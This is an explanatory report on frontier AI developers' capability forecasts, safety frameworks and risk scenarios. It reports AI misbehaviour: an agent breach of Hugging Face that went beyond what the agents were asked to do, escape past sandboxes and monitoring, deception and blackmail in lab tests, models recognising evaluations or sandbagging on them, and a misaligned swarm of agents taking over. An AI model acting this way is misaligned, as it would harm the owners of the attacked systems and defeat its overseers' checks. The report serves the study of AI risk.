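# Near-term AI capabilities and risk scenarios: what frontier developers and their critics expect

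## How a capability forecast becomes a risk scenario

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also build frontier models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further to shape how it answers and which tasks it can carry out. The same model can draft a contract, repair a program and answer questions about viruses. *Frontier AI*, a 2023 discussion paper from the UK government, says that average performance rises fairly predictably with computing power and data, but that nobody can reliably predict which particular abilities a larger model will gain.

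Frontier developers publish capability forecasts along with risk scenarios, which describe how a model's capability could lead to serious harm, whether a person uses the model or it acts by itself. Most also publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear.

One motive is lead time, because safeguards (refusals, monitoring, limits on access, protection of the files that hold the model) take time to build and a company has to start on them before the capability arrives. The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company had so far been able to rely on its models being too weak to pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without protections, but that this was about to end. Another motive is competition. The UK paper argued that developers have too little reason to invest in safety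 because the harms of AI fall largely on people outside the company, and that a developer which binds itself alone may fall behind. A public framework gives rivals and governments something to match. California now also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. A company that forecasts great capability is also describing its own product, which is a good reason to check the forecast against outside evidence.

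### The first frameworks and their successors

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy on 19 September. It covered "catastrophic risks", which the company defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. The UK government wrote its paper for the AI Safety Summit that autumn, and OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had done so.

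Developers have since rewritten much of what they published in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" to its framework in April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

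### The chain from capability to safeguard

Developers build risk scenarios by threat modelling, a practice adopted from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, who include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, do this. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what a model would have to contribute, or start with a capability and work forward to its misuse. Good threat modelling combines both approaches and uses forecasting studies, expert surveys and tabletop exercises.

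A long network intrusion shows each link.

A risk scenario starts with an expected capability. A 2023 UK government paper found that AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take many steps towards a goal, often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial points. It listed long-term memory, better supporting software and more training data from long tasks as possible fixes. The forecast is that agents will become able to follow a plan for hours or days. This matters for hacking because a serious intrusion takes many steps. The attacker has to get in, find the valuable data, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and copy the data out, and a mistake at any stage can end the operation.

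The next step is to identify the obstacle that the capability removes. Few people can do all of this, and they are expensive. Meta expresses this obstacle as a price. In METR's account of Meta's framework, the scenario is a model that compromises a fully patched corporate network from end to end, in a short time or for significantly less than the same service costs on the black market. A capability that removes no obstacle does not create a scenario. For example, a model that writes a passable fraudulent email adds little, since people could always write those. What a model adds is called uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the other tools available.

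A new capability benefits the actors who previously faced the obstacle it removes. A large intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, so Amazon sets its cyber threshold around a moderately skilled person, someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. The actor can also be the model itself. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work for long periods without direction might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed environments for testing) and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

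OpenAI's threshold for harm is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For cyber risks, it has in mind attacks on military or industrial systems.

The company then has to turn the story into a capability threshold, which is a predefined level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and run a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

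Tests determine whether a model meets the threshold. Evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, because an attacker would. They can fail, and the UK paper noted that users frequently find capabilities that tests before release had missed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra. By 1 September, after more evaluations of its own, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Outsiders usually learn of such results from a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover its deployed models together and explain why the company thinks their benefits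 justify the remaining risk.

The last link is the safeguard, which OpenAI requires before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level. In 2025 the company had not yet specified which safeguards would suffice at Critical, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. When Astra came close to that level, OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's files among those controls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was still developing the safeguards when the model that needed them already existed, which forecasting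 is supposed to prevent.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a model's ability to enable extreme harm from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A company may therefore still release a model that crosses a capability threshold, unless the remaining risk is unacceptable. That judgment depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft compares a model with whatever is available now, including models that anyone can download. With a moving baseline, each new model may add only a little risk while the total rises, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this, but a company that uses one may end up restricting a model when a less careful rival has already released an equivalent.

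### Why the same four scenarios recur

METR's comparison lists the threats that each of the twelve policies covered in December 2025. Counting them gives a clear order.

| Scenario | Policies that list it (of 12) | Usual actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 | A person or group with the model's help |
| Cyberattack | 10 | A person or group, or the model itself |
| Automated AI research | 6 | The developer, by speeding up its own work |
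| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 | The model itself |

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing AI, with people directing less and less of it. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend. The table slightly overstates the agreement on cyberattack, since Anthropic listed it only as a capability to investigate and had set no threshold. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still has no threshold for cyberattack, but it does have one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which the edition METR compared lacked. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the new laws in mind, has a section on loss of control. The European code requires its signatories to assess the risk of loss of control.

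The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that qualify a risk for this treatment. The model must add something that existing tools such as search engines do not. The harm must be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible path to it. It must also come so fast, or be so hard to reverse, that there is little time to react once it begins. Biological weapons fit all four almost perfectly. Job losses and biased decisions, which the UK paper discusses at length, mostly fail the last because they build up over time and leave time for ordinary regulation.

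OpenAI uses similar criteria and adds that the capability must be measurable. This requirement is sensible for a policy based on thresholds, but it tilts the list towards dangers that already have tests. OpenAI puts several other capabilities, including a model's ability to underperform deliberately in safety tests, into a lesser category that it studies without setting thresholds.

Persuasion shows how much judgement goes into choosing which risks to track. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 but dropped it in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility, since its own earlier Critical threshold described content able to convince almost anyone to act. Google DeepMind kept "harmful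 manipulation" in its framework, and the European code lists it too. The objection seems at least partly right, because the case for leaving persuasion out depends on how OpenAI defines severe harm, and such definitions vary enormously. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

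### Possible, plausible soon, likely

A developer that includes a scenario in its safety framework considers it possible and very bad, but doesn't necessarily expect it to happen. The Frontier Model Forum says explicitly that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. OpenAI's use of "plausible" as a criterion can be confusing, because it requires only an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, which is closer to what "possible" means in everyday English.

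Showing that a scenario is plausible within a few years requires further evidence, either a trend in the relevant capability or a test result near the threshold. The August announcement about Astra was a claim of this kind, and by September, according to OpenAI, the capability had arrived. Neither announcement was a prediction that someone would use Astra to cause a disaster.

Estimating the likelihood of a scenario requires a probability for every link in the chain. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a dangerous capability has an 80% chance of appearing within three years, that a hostile group then has a 25% chance of getting access to it without safeguards, and that its attack has a 10% chance of causing severe harm. Multiplying these gives 2%, so a person can be nearly certain of the forecast and still think the harm improbable. The calculation can also understate the risk, because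 many groups may try, and may try repeatedly. Nobody has good numbers for most of these links. The Forum concedes that risk estimates for frontier AI are largely qualitative and that the figures that exist often come from consulting experts, whereas nuclear engineers can use records of component failures.

A developer and a critic who disagree about a scenario may still agree on the capability and differ over attackers, defences or how quickly a new tool spreads.

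### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

Forecasts often concern one of three milestones, whose names people use inconsistently. The most quoted definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2023 UK government paper described almost the same thing but set the bar at human experts. It reported that several leading companies believed they might reach that level within the decade, while many other researchers did not expect AI to match general human ability within twenty years. Part of that disagreement may come from different uses of the term, since people call a system AGI whether it beats the average office worker or the best specialist in every field, and those two achievements could be years apart.

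Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could work on its own for days or weeks at tasks a person could do on a computer, and millions of copies would run at once. This definition demands a higher level of intellect than OpenAI's, and it is more specific because it includes the number of copies, which matters as much to Amodei's picture as the ability of each.

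Superintelligence usually means a system well beyond human ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want shared standards to limit how far such systems may exceed people. They treat superintelligence as a matter of degree, and argue that people could lose control of even a system that behaves as intended if its abilities went too far beyond what they can understand. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

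The thresholds in the safety frameworks use none of these three words. Anthropic, for example, calls a model "highly capable" when it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or when AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

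## What Anthropic and OpenAI expect

Leaders of both companies think AI systems may take over much of the work of AI research within about two years, and most of their dated forecasts fall in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's forecasts come mainly from Dario Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a timetable and a list of dangers. The Decoder reported Clark's odds in May, and in June Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls for the industry to slow down.

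OpenAI gave its main date in a September post, *Research acceleration*. Two months later, its chief scientist explained the technical reasoning and published the company's internal measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman released an essay on limits on superintelligence on 30 November, but reports of it mention no arrival date.

These forecasts were still open in early December 2026:

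| Who and when | What they expect | Falls due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A "decent chance" of powerful AI; possibly, models that build the next generation by themselves | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Models could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds | 2027 |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Possibly, a rush of fundamental advances in training | As soon as 2027 |
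| Amodei, September 2026 | A misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A successor model built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei, 2025, repeated January 2026 | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2026 to 2030 |
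| Amodei, September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases | 2031 to 2036 |

Only Clark quantified his uncertainty. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal rather than a prediction.

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, thinking ten times as fast as humans. He sees a very strong chance of such systems within a few years, but says they could take considerably longer and that many of their effects on society would come several years after they arrive. Given these caveats, he would not strictly be wrong if powerful AI had not arrived by January 2028.

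The June forecast of tasks lasting weeks is easier to check. It is based on the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate (here 50%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic cites four minutes for its best model of March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, with a recent doubling time of roughly four months. Three more doublings would give 96 hours by early 2027, or a little over two working weeks. Even the older doubling time of seven months would give about 39 hours, roughly one working week, so the forecast depends much less on the exact rate than on the trend continuing. The forecast also exceeds what anyone can currently measure, since METR could only put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours.

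Favaro and Clark describe three futures. In the first, progress stalls while existing models spread through the economy, which they think is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results, and they think the company is probably heading there. In the third, which is recursive self-improvement, models design and train their own successors while people mostly check the work. They call this plausible but not inevitable. Clark's 60% estimate sounds bolder than the essay he co-wrote a month later, but the two are compatible if the second future is a short stage on the way to the third.

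OpenAI's Pachocki told *Nature* in May 2025 that he expected "substantial progress" in autonomous research by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. He added that AI able to do research and deliver commercial results was closest to what he had once imagined as AGI. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. By September 2026 Amodei was citing an essay by Pachocki to support his own claim that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry.

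### The reasoning behind the dates

Both companies start from the predictable gains that come with more computing power. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document these gains, known as scaling laws. He argues that AI has improved smoothly for a decade, even as public opinion swings every few months between declaring that progress has stalled and declaring a breakthrough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. If that continues, he thinks AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years.

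Pachocki makes a similar argument with a different yardstick. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its cross-entropy loss is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. Lower is better. OpenAI measures this on text held back from training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Below 0.8 came what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. With a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing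 mathematical questions began arriving one after another.

Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.70 would mean about 50%. Pachocki claims that the last few improvements in prediction require ever deeper understanding of the text, so a small fall in the loss can bring a new ability. He expects more new abilities to appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68.

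The evidence for this is a handful of points on one company's curve, and the abilities were matched to the scores afterwards. It gives fair reason to expect further surprises but very little basis for predicting what they will be, and Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Outsiders have doubts about the measure too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief, who shares Pachocki's worry about comparing laboratories.

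The argument also relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer therefore needs a reliable way to score the attempts. Pachocki said in 2025 that the method works best where answers are clearly right or wrong. Human ratings can handle messier tasks, but they do not scale as well. He also said that reasoning models build on what they absorbed when they learned to predict text. The Decoder mentions research suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model apply what it already knows. If so, the forecasts also depend on continued progress in the earlier text-prediction stage. That may be why Pachocki watches that stage so closely, even though his measure leaves out the gains from reasoning.

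A lot of AI research is easy to score, for example by measuring how much faster a program runs. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed the code up without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3x in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code had, so the comparison between models matters more than the exact figure.

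The last part is the feedback loop. If models can do much of the work of building models, each generation shortens the wait for the next. Amodei wrote in January that this loop had already started and might be one or two years from a model autonomously building its successor. By September he believed AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation.

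OpenAI also saw a steep acceleration in 2026 but explains it differently. According to The Free Press Journal, the company attributes the change in its loss curve mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, though AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Both accounts may be true, since each is based mostly on one company and they measure different things. The difference matters for forecasts because progress from investment slows when money or electricity runs short, while progress from automation could keep accelerating for longer on the same hardware.

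### Which step each company doubts

Anthropic's largest doubt about the loop concerns research judgement, the ability to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Favaro and Clark say it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it.

Anthropic's own test is evidence that models' research judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments where the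 researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark reply that the loop may not need much of it. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does best. They concede that any process can go only as fast as its slowest part. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can run at most ten times faster, however quickly machines do the rest. At Anthropic, human code review already became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

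Pachocki worries less about whether progress will continue than about what it will bring. He says OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear next and may not be testing for them. He expects current methods of auditing a model's aims to become less effective, and models to get better at noticing when someone is evaluating them. AI will help with that problem too, but he thinks it probably won't do so fast enough to match the possible acceleration in training. His argument also has a technical gap. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, he expects the loss to improve more slowly even as smaller improvements bring larger increases in intelligence, which would make the loss hardest to interpret when small changes in it matter most.

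### Amodei's five risks, and OpenAI's list

Amodei's January essay treats the country of geniuses as a national security adviser might, asking what could go wrong once it exists.

**The systems themselves turn against people.** Amodei thinks this could happen even though developers train models to obey, and he cites deception and blackmail in laboratory tests. He rejects the argument that training inevitably makes models seek power, because it assumes a model has one coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers find something closer to a collection of humanlike personas inherited from the training text. He argues instead that training is unpredictable, that some of the strange behaviour it produces will persist, and that some of that behaviour will be destructive. Good AI systems may not be able to restrain bad ones, he says, because most developers use similar training methods and their systems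 could fail together. Testing before release offers limited reassurance, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests.

**Individuals or small groups use them to cause mass destruction.** Amodei worries most about biology. At present, most people able to make a plague are highly trained and have careers and a lot to lose, while most people who would want to release one lack the skill. A model that could guide an ordinary person through the process over weeks or months would give that skill to people with the motive. He thinks the best objection is that disturbed loners may lack the patience or prefer other kinds of violence. He calls this flimsy protection, since a determined terrorist group would have the patience and the motive only has to arise once. He is less worried about cyberattacks because they kill fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up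 with them.

**A state or company uses AI to seize power.** Amodei worries about this more than about misuse by small groups. The tools would be autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. Dictators have always depended on people who can refuse orders, and AI could reduce that dependence. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He argues that nuclear weapons may not deter such a power, because AI might find hidden submarines or because a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to retaliate.

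**The economy changes too fast.** Amodei thinks annual growth of 10–20% may be possible, alongside severe unemployment. He argues that farm workers displaced by machines could move to factories, but AI covers so many mental abilities at once that it will also be good at the new jobs. Developers also fix its weaknesses within months, including those that would normally keep human workers useful. He thinks slow adoption by businesses will only delay the disruption. He also fears concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output, which would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's fortune already exceeded that when Amodei wrote.

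**Indirect effects of rapid progress.** This is his category for problems nobody has thought of yet. His examples include much longer lives, modified human intelligence, addiction to AI companions, and people who live well but without freedom because they let an AI system tell them what to do at every moment. He also wonders how people will find purpose when machines do everything better.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a shorter formal list, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The list overlaps with Amodei's first two risks but has no category for coups, unemployment or loss of purpose. This is partly because OpenAI requires a tracked capability to be measurable, and there is no test for whether a model will help entrench a dictatorship in ten years.

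Altman and Brockman's essay adds a concern as large as those Amodei raises, that people could lose control over even a well-behaved superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender "humanity's control over its own future". Amodei comes closest to this concern when he describes a person who lives well by following a machine's instructions, which he covers in a few lines under indirect effects.

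### Pace and distance

In January Amodei considered it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow AI. He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. By September he wanted the industry to slow down, because of the acceleration since the summer and the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could control a network of hijacked computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

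Amodei had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Current models are useful for that research, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them before capabilities become critical would greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's main concern is therefore the pace of development, above all in a loop where models improve models. In a second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei described a short waiting period as a step towards "a speed limit to prevent full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

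OpenAI's main concern is how far a system exceeds people, however it was developed. Pachocki recommends perplexity partly because it would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process" (quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*). Business Standard drew the same contrast when it compared the two companies' statements of 30 November.

Anthropic worries more about a runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and OpenAI worries more about how intelligent the resulting system would be. If a laboratory banned AI from its research and took fifteen years to build a system vastly more intelligent than any person, most of Anthropic's concern about a runaway loop would disappear, but OpenAI's concern would remain in full. The opposite would be true if a laboratory automated all its research overnight but produced only a slightly superhuman system. In practice, each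 company shares the other's concern to some degree. OpenAI's Pachocki wants limits because he expects training to advance faster than monitoring, and Anthropic's Amodei wants time before models reach "critical levels of capability". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman also replied to the September essay, agreeing on the need to pace the frontier.

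In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough for developers to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and expects the work to take many years. Amodei's whole position rests on his confidence that it would be enough, since he still regards stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable.

### Do the forecasts serve the companies?

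Developers have a financial incentive to predict powerful AI soon, because investors who expect a "country of geniuses" in 2027 will pay a lot for a share of it. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic published its June warning as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. In September, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) raised the same problem about Anthropic and xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed Amodei's call. Rules written around the dangers of frontier models may also favor established companies that can afford to comply. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

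The companies respond by pointing to what they have given up to be cautious. Amodei says that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He also says that Anthropic supported state transparency laws that exempt smaller companies, and backed export controls and AI regulation when these were at odds with government policy. OpenAI says that its September pause in training hurt its competitive position. It has also shared perplexity scores, which give rivals a clearer view of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), a regular critic of the company, thanked it for accepting that disadvantage.

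These costs are good evidence that the companies believe at least some of what they say about danger, but weaker evidence that they are making a sacrifice, because investors may reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the waiting period and a delay to the company's next model, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei says that Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold in the year people warned him that speaking out on policy would hurt it.

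A sincere forecast can also get the date wrong. People who work every day with a fast-improving technology may honestly overestimate how long the improvement will last, and they would still pay for safeguards. The commercial objection is a reason not to trust a forecast merely because Amodei or Altman made it, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts are false, since a company with a transformative product would have the same incentive to advertise it.

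## What Google DeepMind and Meta expect

Anthropic and OpenAI put dates on their forecasts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) instead sets out the company's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI and lists five assumptions behind it. The plan addresses "Exceptional AGI", a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

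### Five assumptions

The plan assumes that developers will keep building AI as they do now, by applying more computing power, more data and better algorithms to systems that learn and search. Computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. About every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance. Together, these trends amount to roughly an elevenfold increase in effective computing power each year.

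Shah and colleagues think this could continue until 2030. They cite a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, which examined electricity, chips, data and the minimum time each training step takes, and concluded that none of these was likely to prevent a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by then. They also doubt that a rival approach will take over, because companies have already committed money, equipment and staff to the current one, though they acknowledge that rising costs could push developers to seek a cheaper one. If progress stalled, the plan would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. A new approach would be a bigger problem, because much of the plan would no longer suit the systems companies were building.

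The plan also assumes that AI will not stop improving at human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and AI predicts the shapes of proteins better than scientists can. AI systems have also become more general. The authors looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the best humans and found none, though they admit this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal". Chess has a clear winner and scientists can check a predicted protein against a real one, so these examples are weaker evidence about work that is hard to score. Even if AI stopped at expert level, many fast copies of a system might achieve things that people cannot. People would struggle to supervise such systems alone, so the plan is to have AI help. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while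 a person judges.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says only that powerful AI is plausible by 2030. The forecasts it reviews differ by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, while a survey the year before had put that date at 2060. The paper therefore favours safeguards that a company can quickly add to its existing training methods, and leaves aside theoretical work that might offer stronger guarantees but take many years.

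They also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, and use a model from economics to show what this would require. If A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the amount of research effort, then

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β reflects how much harder further improvements become as software gets better, and λ reflects how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware c, better software means more research, so I = cA and

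dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

A runaway requires λ/β to exceed 1, because only then does each doubling of efficiency take less time than the one before. The authors cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess and a median above 1 for several other fields, but these figures are too uncertain to settle whether the ratio exceeds 1. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which pushes its growth estimates too high, but it also assumes that nobody adds hardware, which pushes them too low.

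The remaining assumption, approximate continuity, is that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without sudden large jumps. It may still rise very quickly in calendar time.

### Testing each generation before the next

Continuity lets a company test its safeguards on the current model, find out where they fail and fix them before a much stronger model arrives. For example, if models' hacking ability improves steadily, the company can improve its misuse detection before a model becomes dangerous. Releasing models in stages also helps reveal abilities that tests missed. Without continuity, safeguards would have to work against arbitrarily capable systems that nobody had been able to study.

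Shah and colleagues have reasonable evidence that progress is smooth on average. One study they cite predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in a single step. Both cases they describe followed an increase of roughly tenfold or more in the computing power used for training.

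They can tolerate surprises that are rare and confined to one ability, because a model's other weaknesses would probably stop it from carrying out a complex plan. This is more reassuring for scenarios that require many skills than for those where a single skill is the main obstacle. OpenAI's Pachocki expects small improvements in prediction to bring unforeseen abilities, and he could be right even if average performance keeps rising smoothly.

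The most serious objection is that automated AI research would invalidate the assumption. If AI systems did the work of thousands of researchers, a company could make several generations of progress before it finished testing one generation. By November 2026, thezvi put the chance of full automation of AI research during 2027 at not far below 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*).

The authors agree that this could produce a large jump in capabilities relative to calendar time, but argue that continuity would still hold because the research effort going into AI would have jumped too. They add in a footnote that a drastic enough acceleration relative to those inputs would count as a discontinuity. Safety research would also need AI's help, and with that help, the amount of preparation for each new model might stay roughly the same.

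This answer preserves the definition of continuity, but the plan then depends on safety work speeding up as much as everything else. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new generation arrives every six months and takes two months to test. If development became ten times faster, a generation would arrive about every 18 days, and testing would have to take about six days. AI could write and run many of the tests, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

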